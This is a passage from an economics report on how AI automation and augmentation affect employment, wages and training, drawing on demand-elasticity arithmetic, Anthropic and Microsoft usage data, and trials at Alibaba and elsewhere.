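A simple calculation shows how much depends on the customer. Suppose that labour is a product's only cost and that firms pass on every saving. An assistant that makes each worker 25% more productive cuts the labour in each unit by 20%, because 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. A free machine that takes over a fifth of the work also cuts it by 20%. The price falls by 20% in both cases. If ε is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, employment becomes

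0.8^(1 − ε)

of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 12% and employment falls to 89%. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 56% and employment grows to 125%. At exactly 1, nothing changes. The mode appears nowhere in the formula.

Real products also have costs other than labour, which makes job growth less likely. If labour is half of the cost, the same tools lower the price by 10%, and even with an elasticity of 2 employment falls to 99% of its original level. Employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.1.

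Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, turns this into a general objection. A tool can expand what workers can do, but whether that makes them more valuable depends on the surrounding economy. Fertiliser makes farm workers more productive without automating any of their tasks, but it reduces the need for farm labour because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Tadepalli also gives the example of bank tellers, whose jobs survived the cash machine because banks opened more branches. Following an essay by David Oks, Tadepalli attributes the later fall in teller jobs to the iPhone, which let customers bank without visiting a branch.

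The fertiliser example is the better of the two. Tadepalli counts the iPhone as a technology that expands workers' abilities, but for tellers the task model would class it as automation, because software and customers took over the deposits and transfers that had brought people into branches. Mobile banking replaced most of what the branch was for, a larger change than cash machines, which took over one of the teller's tasks.

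Demand can also sustain an occupation that AI seems about to replace. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said about ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI now helps spot tumours, flag urgent scans and draft reports, yet the United States is short of radiologists, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Tadepalli would class the ageing population as a fact about the economy, not the tool.

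### Equal savings, unequal job losses

The formula leaves out the mode because the two tools in the example remove the same amount of labour and cost nothing. Few machines are free, so it is fairer to compare tools that lower the price by the same amount.

If the free machine is replaced by one that takes over two fifths of the work at half the cost of the people it replaces, the product again becomes 20% cheaper, so demand rises by the same amount as with the assistant. But each unit now needs 40% less labour instead of 20% less.

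| Employment after a 20% price cut (before = 100) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant makes workers 25% more productive | 89 | 125 |
| Machine does two fifths of the work at half the cost | 67 | 94 |

This seems the best reply to Tadepalli. Whether a cheaper product means more jobs or fewer depends on the economy, but at any given elasticity the automated firm employs fewer people, because part of each sale now pays for the machine. Some of that money pays people who build and run machines, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that studies of the United States since the Second World War find such effects across industries to be fairly small.

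The reply has a limit. If an assistant's licence fee took half of the saving, the assistant would cut labour by 20% but the price by only 10%. At an elasticity of 2, employment would fall from 100 to 99, whereas a free machine would raise it to 125. The effect on employment depends on how much labour a tool removes for each percentage point it takes off the price. Automation usually removes more, but a cheap machine can leave more people employed than an expensive assistant.

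### Expert and inexpert tasks

Two machines that remove the same amount of work can also have opposite effects on who qualifies for the work that remains. When computers took over the simple tasks of accounting clerks, the number of clerks fell and their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their difficult tasks instead, and their numbers rose while their pay fell. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this with a model in which people can do any task up to their own level of expertise, and every worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Removing the hardest task therefore lets more people qualify, while removing an easy one makes the expertise of those who stay scarcer and better paid.

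Between 1980 and 2018, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them, much as the task model predicts. Employment fell in occupations where the required level of expertise rose. Wages rise by 18% when an occupation's expertise requirement rises by one standard deviation. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in how many workers firms want, and a change in expertise as a change in how many people can do the job.

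Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above 1. On that assumption, cheaper bookkeeping would by itself have created jobs, so only a shortage of qualified people can explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. They acknowledge that firms may instead have had all the bookkeeping they needed, which would make the clerks another of Tadepalli's cases. The rise in clerks' pay supports their explanation, since weaker demand alone would push pay down. But average pay also rises if the least qualified clerks leave first.

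Satellite navigation has made it possible for more people to drive taxis, and ride-hailing firms removed the need for a taxi licence. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States grew by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Software that diagnoses patients might similarly let nurse practitioners take on work now reserved for doctors, if licensing rules allow it.

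*LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2026), defines the modes by what the technology removes. In "automation" it removes the expertise, though labour may remain, as in ride-hailing, while in "collaboration" it removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting. Accounting software therefore counts as collaboration, even though it does tasks that clerks once did.

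The same tool can both automate and augment work within one occupation. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to free senior programmers from routine work and raise their pay. For juniors, writing basic code is the expert part of the job, so they predict lower starting pay and possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build enter without deep technical skill. Xu and colleagues instead predict that a firm that automates its juniors' tasks will employ fewer juniors and raise its entry requirement. In their model, juniors are left with harder problems after AI writes the easy code, whereas in Autor and Thompson's they are left with describing what the program should do. Evidence of falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations fits Xu and colleagues' prediction better so far.

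The direction of the effect can also change over time. Amazon's inventory systems first made warehouse work require less thinking, so more people could do it. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs may become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

### Who pays to train experts

The number of jobs today also affects how many experts there will be later, because juniors learn by working. In Ide's model, automating entry-level work can weaken that learning across generations. Garicano and Rayo study why a firm would pay for the learning.

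A trained junior can leave for a competitor, so the firm has to earn back the cost of training beforehand. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of law firms, which bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. The junior accepts lower pay in return for skills, and the firm keeps the difference between that pay and what it bills. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior has little work left that could cover the cost of training.

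A stripped-down version of the model by Garicano and Rayo shows where their threshold of e, or about 2.72, for the ratio of expert to novice output comes from. Let Y be an expert's yearly output, T the length of training in years, and r the rate at which people discount the future. The junior works for nothing during training and can leave at any time to earn whatever they can already produce. The firm therefore has to teach slowly enough that finishing the training is always worth more than leaving. After t years, the most a junior can be able to produce is

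Y × e^(−r(T − t))

The firm keeps this output until training ends. When training begins, the output is worth Y × T × e^(−rT), which is greatest when T = 1/r. With training of that length, the junior starts out producing Y/e, or 37% of an expert's output.

If AI can produce less than 37% of an expert's output, juniors already start above its level, and the firm has no reason to change their training. If AI can produce more, the firm has to bring juniors up to the AI's level at the outset, which leaves less knowledge to offer them in exchange for their work. With a discount rate of 20% a year, training lasts five years before AI. An AI that matches half of an expert's output shortens it to three and a half years and lowers the training's value to the firm by 6%. An AI that matches 80% shortens it to 13 months and halves that value, unless the AI also makes experts much more productive.

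The mode therefore also matters in a way that the elasticity formula does not capture. A machine that takes over a fifth of the work will usually take the easiest fifth, which is the work that makes juniors worth employing. An assistant that speeds everyone up by 25% saves as much labour but leaves juniors with work to exchange for training, though it may change how much they learn from that work.

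A firm that stops training workers doesn't have to account for the harm to other firms. Autor and Thompson point out that firms can't all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to fill the gap if AI removes entry-level work on a large scale, provided that experts remain valuable enough to justify the expense of training them.

### If AI takes over much of cognitive work

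Korinek, Jones and co-authors, writing for an institute run by the AI company Anthropic, use the task model to build scenarios of what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. They assume AI affects tasks only in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62% of workers. In the model, people who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work elsewhere, and many take a long time to find it. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

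| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
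| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work. The economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but total wages are almost the same, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Electricians and nurses become scarcer relative to everything else and earn far more, while almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

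The scenarios change the amount of AI use and the mode together, so a comparison between them can't show which matters more. A formula in the paper can. Korinek and colleagues assume that a task done with AI becomes cheaper by the same amount in either mode, which is why their estimate of the productivity gain doesn't depend on the mode. The share of a task's former labour that leaves cognitive work does depend on it:

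ψ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ψ)(1 − e^(−(1 − σ)a))

Here ψ is the share of AI use that automates, ρ is the number of new tasks for each one automated, a is the cost saving (in logarithms), and σ is how much spending shifts towards tasks that become cheaper, which serves as the demand elasticity. With the substantial scenario's values, augmentation frees 20% of a task's labour and automation frees 75%, after allowing for new tasks.

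The next table shows how far, according to the formula, cognitive employment would fall or rise once everyone had found a new job. The mode, the share of suitable work that people do with AI, and σ vary, while everything else stays as in the substantial scenario.

| Change in cognitive employment | All use augments | 75% automates | All use automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 40% of suitable work, σ = 0.5 | −1.5% | −4.8% | −6.0% |
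| AI does 80% of suitable work, σ = 0.5 | −3.1% | −10.4% | −13.2% |
| AI does 40% of suitable work, σ = 1.5 | +1.8% | −3.8% | −6.0% |

In Korinek and colleagues' model, cognitive occupations lose about half as many jobs when AI use doubles and is all augmentation as when it stays the same and is all automation. This supports the claim that mode matters more than adoption, but it assumes that each mode saves the same amount of money. The result also depends on how customers respond, represented by σ. The model sets σ at 0.5, while published estimates range from below 1 to above it. If σ is above 1, augmentation adds cognitive jobs, while automation still removes them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

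The model probably exaggerates the difference between the modes because it assumes that automated tasks need no human labour. At Alibaba's automated desk, support workers check the AI's work and take over when it fails. The model also treats all workers in cognitive occupations as identical, so it can't show whether beginners lose more than experienced staff.

Looking only at headcount could miss much of the harm. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly. If it adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, the same loss of demand for cognitive workers would leave 2.6% of them unemployed instead of 17.9%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI.

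Peter McCrory, one of the model's creators, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". The model, however, treats the split between automation and augmentation as a feature of the technology rather than a choice firms make. The shares of 75% and 90% are assumptions about 2030, and only the modest scenario's 50% is close to the share Korinek and colleagues find in records of current AI chatbot use.

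## Usage records: which mode people and firms use

Korinek and colleagues had to assume how much AI use would be automation in 2030, but there are records of what people ask an AI to do now. The most detailed are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic has published since early 2025 on the use of its chatbot, Claude. The first report classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. In later reports, automation accounted for as much as 49% of chats, and for 77% of use where firms build Claude into their own software. What these figures show about work depends on how Anthropic produces them.

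### How the index sorts a conversation

In the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Anthropic distinguishes five ways of using Claude and counts two as automation and three as augmentation. The examples below are invented and are all set at a support desk.

| Pattern | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | A worker asks for an apology to a customer whose parcel is a week late, and takes the first answer | Automation |
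| Feedback loop | A worker asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up refunds, pastes back the error message it produces, and repeats this until the formula works | Automation |
| Task iteration | A worker asks for a standard reply, then wants a warmer opening and a shorter ending | Augmentation |
| Learning | A worker asks how refunds work when the customer paid with a gift card | Augmentation |
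| Validation | A worker pastes in a reply they wrote and asks whether it explains the returns policy correctly | Augmentation |

A feedback loop and task iteration can look alike, since both involve repeated exchanges between the user and the AI. In a feedback loop, the user mainly reports what happened when they tried the result, while in task iteration they judge the result themselves and ask for changes.

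Claude also sorts the conversations. Anthropic instructs it to choose the pattern that appears most often in each one, or none if no pattern clearly fits. Anthropic's researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and agreed with Claude's label in 90.7% of them.

Claude then discards conversations unrelated to any occupation and matches each of the rest to a task in O*NET, the Labor Department's database, which lists nearly 20,000 tasks. That is too many for the model to consider at once, so Anthropic arranged them in a tree with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups below them and single tasks at the bottom. Claude picks the best branch at each level until it reaches a task. The researchers accepted 95% of its choices at the top of the tree and 86% at the bottom. When several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of its conversations.

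This gives every occupation an automation ratio, which is the share of conversations about its tasks that are directive or feedback loops, and an augmentation ratio, which is the share that follow the other three patterns. Suppose Claude matches 200 conversations to support workers' tasks. If 70 are directive, 20 are feedback loops, 100 follow the other three patterns and 10 fit none, the automation ratio is 45% and the augmentation ratio is 50%.

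The ratios are less reliable for single occupations than for the economy as a whole. Anthropic repeated its matching a second way, grouping similar conversations first and then matching each group to a task. The two methods agreed closely on each broad occupational category's share of use, with a correlation of at least 0.95, but the correlation fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. This noise carries over into studies that combine the occupation ratios with payroll records.

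### The figures from 2025 to 2026

In its January report, Anthropic (2026) restates the first edition's split as 56% to 41%, leaving 3% for conversations that fit neither mode. The table also includes the API, which firms and developers use to connect Claude to their own software.

| Conversations from | Augmentation, chat | Automation, chat | Directive, chat | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
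| December 2024 | 56% | 41% | 27% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in chats with Claude for the first time, but three months later augmentation was ahead again. API use was much more automated throughout. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that only 12% of API use was augmentation in August 2025. Automation was the more common mode in 97% of the tasks that API customers gave Claude, compared with 47% of tasks in chats.

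Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation in chats rose slightly in February because of more learning and validation, while automation in the API fell sharply. Its June report gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, and uses the automation share mainly to compare people who answered a linked survey. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the index's public dashboard since June 26.

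### What moved the figures

Some of the change in automation's measured share comes from changes in how Anthropic classified conversations. For the August 2025 edition, it switched to a newer version of Claude to sort them. When Appel and colleagues ran the same conversations through the older version, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose clearly, so the switch does not fully explain the increase since the first edition. But if the older version left about as many conversations unsorted, augmentation would still have been ahead of automation in August. Automation then fell by four percentage points from August to November, as much as the difference between the two versions, and Anthropic changed the classifier again in between. Anthropic rightly calls the effect of such changes modest, but the trend is also modest.

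New product features probably account for more of the change. Between August and November 2025, Claude gained file creation and memory across chats. Anthropic suggests that such features encouraged people to work alongside Claude, but doesn't test this.

Programmers were moving from the chat window to Claude Code, an agent that carries out multi-step programming jobs and whose requests appear in the API records. According to Anthropic, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chats between August 2025 and February 2026 and rose by 14% in the API. This shift could raise or lower the share of automation in chats. Anthropic describes the coding that left as mostly augmentation, so losing it would raise the automation share. But nearly all feedback loops in the first report, which count as automation, were about coding, so losing those would lower it.

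The sharp fall in the automation share of API use in February 2026 is the oddest result, because agents were taking on more work at the time. Every record is classified as automation, augmentation or neither, so if automation fell sharply and augmentation rose only slightly, most of the difference must have gone to "neither". Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and a request to read one file may fit none of the five patterns that Anthropic designed for a person talking to a chatbot. If that is the explanation, the measured automation share fell because agents were doing more of the work by themselves.

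Anthropic acknowledges in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The report therefore compares products by autonomy, rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy is separate from automation. For example, a request to translate a paragraph is fully automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in chat and Cowork, a related agent product. About two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more of the same kind of work, and the rest because they use Claude Code for different work. The difference in delegation is clearest for blog posts. A typical chat that produces one takes 13 rounds of back and forth, while a typical Claude Code session takes a single human request. The overall gap narrows to 0.26 points when the products run on the same class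 of model.

This is some of the best evidence in the index that deployment mode depends on design, since the mode differs between tools even for similar work. It is not proof, because people may choose Claude Code because they already want to delegate.

In February 2026, 42% of Claude chats were personal, up from 35% in November, as new subscribers brought more casual questions. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on holiday. People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and iterated more than newer users, the opposite of what Anthropic had expected a year earlier. They may have learned that iterating gets better results, or those who never found a good use for Claude may have left.

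A similar pattern holds across countries. Appel and colleagues find that in countries with more Claude use per person, a smaller share of that use is automation, even after adjusting for differences in tasks. If wider or longer use itself shifts people towards augmentation, comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the adoption rate.

### Where automation ends

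Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, use data from the same index and report that 78.7% of AI interactions are augmentation. They count only directive use (21.3%) as automation and include feedback loops (32.5%) in augmentation. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, which would make the split 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

Jadhav and Danve label feedback loops differently from Anthropic and also report a larger share of them. Feedback loops make up 10% to 14% of conversations in Anthropic's chat figures, less than half of Jadhav and Danve's share. Jadhav and Danve use the mix of patterns in 3,364 tasks, so a rare task may count for as much as a common one. Counting feedback loops as augmentation in Anthropic's chat figures for November 2025 would raise augmentation from 52% to 65% and lower automation from 45% to 32%.

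Anthropic's label seems the better one. Jadhav and Danve describe feedback loops as people refining the AI's output, but that is Anthropic's definition of task iteration. The support worker with the broken formula carries messages between the spreadsheet and Claude rather than refining anything, and an agent that could open the spreadsheet would not need the worker. Agents now do much of what programmers once did in feedback loops.

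Automation and augmentation are still hard to tell apart, even for Anthropic. Its June 2026 report illustrates a feedback loop, which counts as automation, with someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the first report's definitions, that user is refining the output, so the example would be task iteration, a form of augmentation. Given this ambiguity, a difference of a few percentage points between two editions is weak evidence that usage has changed.

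Conversation length is also an unclear sign of whether people are automating or augmenting their work. In June, Anthropic compared work chats on tasks from the best-paid and worst-paid thirds of occupations. In chats on tasks from the best-paid third, users took 1.53 times as many turns and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like augmentation than displacement, since people stay involved in the most valuable work. But some of the extra turns could also come from users pasting back error messages.

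### What a conversation leaves out

The 77% is probably too high as a measure of how often firms leave people out of the task. If a firm built an assistant like Alibaba's on Claude, its software would send each customer's message through the API and ask for a draft reply. Every request would look directive, so the index would record automation even if a support worker rewrote the draft or ignored it. Anthropic also sees each API request and response without any link to earlier exchanges, so it would miss some back and forth even if it took place.

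Readers can just as easily make the opposite error of assuming that augmentation protects jobs. A support worker who repeatedly polishes every reply with Claude raises the augmentation ratio. If the employer then cuts jobs because each worker handles more chats, the ratio stays the same, since the conversations don't include what the firm did with the time saved.

The index also doesn't show who would otherwise have done the task. Anthropic asks Claude which task the assistant performed, but it bases the mode on what the user wanted. The first report lists advice on digestive health among the tasks with the most learning conversations, and many of the people asking are presumably patients. The index matches such a conversation to a medical occupation and counts it as augmentation, although no doctor took part and Claude may have answered in a doctor's place. The same goes for a student who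 asks Claude to explain algebra instead of asking a tutor. Inside a firm, a junior employee who takes questions to Claude instead of a senior colleague would also count as augmentation, whereas Xu and colleagues would call it automation at the level of the experts.

The automation ratio measures attempts to delegate work, since a failed directive request still raises it. By Claude's own assessment, 49% of API requests succeeded in November 2025, compared with 67% of chats. The ratio also counts each conversation once, whether the conversation replaces a minute of work or a day.

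Anthropic has also used the records to estimate how jobs would change if Claude took over the tasks people already bring to it. Those tasks need 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the US economy, so the remaining work would be less demanding. Travel agents, for example, would lose trip planning and keep ticketing. But real estate managers' work would require more skill, because they would lose record-keeping and keep negotiations.

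This resembles what Autor and Thompson found for clerks, but the calculation removes a task whether people use Claude to automate it or to help them do it. A travel agent who plans trips with Claude's help is counted as no longer planning them. The estimates therefore describe how entry requirements would change if those tasks were fully automated. They also use years of education to measure how demanding a task is, and Anthropic notes that this can rate an electrician's skilled wiring work as undemanding.

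The sample is narrow too. The chat figures cover individual accounts, not those that companies buy for their staff, and only 46% of the chats in November 2025 were for work. The API data are closer to business use, but the August 2025 data came from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic.

All of this evidence concerns users of one company, Anthropic, which sells the tool. It's unclear which way this would bias the figures, since augmentation reassures the public while automation appeals to firms that want to cut costs. Outsiders can regroup the patterns in Anthropic's published task-level data, as Jadhav and Danve did, but they can't read the conversations to check the labels.

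### Microsoft's two-sided measure

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, avoids part of this difficulty by classifying the user's goal and the AI's action separately. It covers 200,000 US conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot. The researchers used a language model to match each goal and each action to work activities from a list of 332. The list comes from the same government database as Anthropic's tasks, but the activities are broader and cut across occupations. When a patient asks about digestive health, for example, the user's goal might be to look up medical information, while the AI's action is to advise a patient.

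The lists of users' goals and AI actions have nothing in common in 40% of conversations. People can use AI to help with an occupation's work if its activities often appear among users' goals, and the AI can do some of that work itself if they often appear among its actions. A single conversation can count as help for one occupation and as work done by the AI in another, but the index can't record both because it uses a single label.

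On this measure, AI mostly assists in occupations with a lot of physical work, such as food preparation and repairs, and performs more of the tasks itself in media and financial operations. Tomlinson and colleagues also find that AI can help people with more of their work than it can do directly, which fits the idea that most jobs contain both tasks AI can assist with and tasks it can perform.

A chatbot answers mostly in words, so this method records it as mostly explaining and advising, whatever the user is doing. That makes teachers and advisers look replaceable even when the user would never have gone to one. The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model and human reviewers was 0.40, and agreement among the reviewers was 0.51.

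Microsoft has better data on use inside firms than Anthropic's chat records provide. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that more than a million companies use. Between 82% and 89% of its use is for work. Almost 60% of requests are for information or for improvements to existing text. An average conversation contains 1.68 activities on the user's side and 3.26 on Copilot's, and Counts and colleagues describe the use as generally assistive.

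A single request to improve a report can set off several Copilot activities, so the larger number on Copilot's side doesn't mean that it takes over more work than it supports. But the label "assistive" partly reflects the product, since the study covers only the chat window and excludes Copilot's features inside documents and email. If a company's staff polished reports with Copilot while software the company built on an API answered its customers, Microsoft's records would show augmentation and the API provider's would show automation at the same firm.

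## Experiments: what each mode does to output and learning

Usage records show how people work with AI, but not what would have happened if the same people had worked with it differently. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people to different ways of working. A weaker method relies on the order in which a firm happens to introduce a tool.

### Suggested replies

The best-known result, which is of the weaker kind, comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 support workers at a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare workers who had it with workers still waiting for it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and suggested replies that workers could send, edit or ignore.

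Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. The best workers gained little or nothing, and their conversations got slightly worse. A worker with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as one with more than six months' experience without it. New workers also became less likely to quit.

This fits the assumption in Xu and colleagues' model that augmentation helps most those who know least. It is less clear whether the entry requirement would also fall, because in that model a modest speed-up on familiar work can cancel the effect. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, which suggests that the assistant extended what workers could solve. But the share of chats that workers resolved rose only a little, so most of the 15% gain came from speed.

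Alibaba's trial of its own assistant gives cleaner evidence because the company chose at random who got it. Ni and colleagues report that 2,895 of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year's service, had the assistant for four weeks from January 2024. Workers with the assistant identified customers' problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem just as often as before.

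The effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only 22% of their chats, and 18% of workers never used them. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions had about four times the effect of having access to them, shortening a chat by about 4% and raising its rating by 0.18 points. Using them still didn't reduce repeat contacts. The assistant made Alibaba's service quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems, which counts against the idea that it let workers handle problems they couldn't handle before.

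Among support workers at Alibaba, the weakest again gained most from the assistant. Those in the top fifth had lower ratings and more repeat contacts with it than without it. The workers handle several chats at once, and the top performers stayed away from each chat for longer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

Programming trials show a similar split by experience. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of AI in software engineering, three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that an AI assistant raised completed tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. In a much smaller trial, 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they had expected to be at least 20% faster. Coding tools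 have improved a great deal since, so they may no longer slow such developers down. Developers may well still misjudge how much time the tools save, which would make surveys that ask workers for such estimates less reliable.

Augmentation can also make results worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the AI alone or the best people alone. A manager who cared only about output would not always choose augmentation, even where it helps beginners.

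### The same desk, automated

In August 2024 Alibaba ran a second trial, this time of the AI that talks to customers directly. It gave the system to 302 of 647 workers, chosen at random, for 17 days. Wang and colleagues compare these workers with the rest, before and during the trial. About 6% of chats were standardised ones that the AI could attempt. Among these, chats handled by workers with the system were about 15% shorter, and their ratings were 0.41 points lower.

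Only 35% of the chats that the AI started ended without a person stepping in. The table shows what happened in each kind of chat, compared with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. (The changes in time differ from the percentages in the paper, which are differences in logarithms.)

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Time | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
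| The worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points, weak evidence |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The comparisons in these rows were not randomized. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one from the control group, and a chat that ended with an angry customer may have been difficult from the start.

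Customers rated the AI lower even when it finished the chat alone and they had no more reason than usual to come back. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its communication style. Workers who took over could rescue the chat when the problem was technical, though this took extra time, but they mostly couldn't when the customer was already angry. With angry customers, they replied more slowly, wrote less and proposed fewer solutions than in other chats they took over, as if they had judged the case lost. The monitoring software tended to flag anger late in a conversation, and workers who trusted their own judgement stepped in earlier and did better.

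These failures reduce the labour that AI saves in Xu and colleagues' model. With the example's values for checking and redoing work, an AI saves 62% of the labour on its tasks if it fails on 10% of them, but only 18% if it fails on 65%, which is how often a person took over at Alibaba. The model also does not account for customers who dislike a correct answer.

Treated workers also did unexpectedly better on the chats that the AI never touched. These chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, because workers switched away from them less often when the AI handled some of the standard cases. They made up 94% of all chats, so they probably account for more than half of the overall time saving of about 3%. A firm that moved its AI supervisors to a separate team would lose this benefit. Wang and colleagues expect that supervisors who no longer handled ordinary chats would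 also lose some of their skill and spend their days with customers the AI had annoyed.

In the two Alibaba trials, the automated system saved about 3% of chat time over all chats and the assistant about 1%. The assistant raised ratings slightly, whereas the automated system lowered them on standardised chats and did not significantly change the overall average. Neither clearly changed how often customers had to come back, though that result is fragile for the automated system, because repeat contacts on standardised chats rise significantly when Wang and colleagues analyse the data by the hour instead of by the day.

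But Alibaba never compared the two systems directly. The first trial included only new workers and only chats about orders, while the second included workers with about a year's service on average and covered a wider range of enquiries. The systems also came from different stages of a fast-moving technology. Still, the trials support the view that the two modes carry different risks in the same job, since the assistant's harms fell on the best workers and the automated system's fell on customers.

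### Automating one step of a longer process

In other trials, AI handles the opening stage of a process and people do the rest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe one in telemarketing, in which an experimenter randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents who worked with or without a chatbot. The chatbot did the routine first part and filtered out people with no interest in buying. Skilled agents gained most. Less skilled agents took longer because only the hard customers now reached them.

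Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this augmentation, since skilled agents could concentrate on the difficult part, and they call suggested replies at a support desk automation, since the AI does some of the worker's thinking. This report's definitions give the opposite labels. The result matches what Xu and colleagues predict for junior-level automation, where the easy work disappears and the remaining work is more demanding, but it comes from a small group of forty agents.

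A much larger trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested AI job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants it was an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the main results compare the 53,660 applications that went directly to either a human or an AI interviewer.

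Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, an increase of 12%. Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be employed a month later. Much of that difference comes from the extra offers. Among applicants who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were about 6% more likely to start and about 6% more likely to still be employed a month later.

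Recruiters' leniency toward interviews they didn't conduct does not fully explain the extra offers. They did give AI interviews higher scores, mostly by marking applicants as medium instead of low, and they relied more on the language test when deciding. But if leniency were the only cause, the additional hires should have been worse, and they weren't. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also find no fall in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the results to consistency. Some recruiters' interviews skip topics or wander, while the AI interviews varied less and still responded to what each applicant said.

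When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI interviewer over a person, and they had lower test scores on average than those who asked for a person. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 6.0% to 3.3% with AI interviews. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical faults disrupted another 7% of interviews.

AI interviews didn't speed up hiring overall. Among people who got the job after a remote interview, the median wait for a decision rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because recruiters still made the decisions and now had to review conversations they hadn't taken part in. New hires started after a median of 22 days instead of 19. AI interviews also didn't clearly save money at Philippine wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs $2.48 and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, not including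 a $10,000 setup cost. At the top of that range, the employer would never recover the setup cost.

The recruiter's job lost its interviews and kept its judgements, which, in Autor and Thompson's terms, raises the expertise it requires if judging applicants is the harder part. The trial doesn't show whether the company went on to employ fewer recruiters. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the company after the study ended.)

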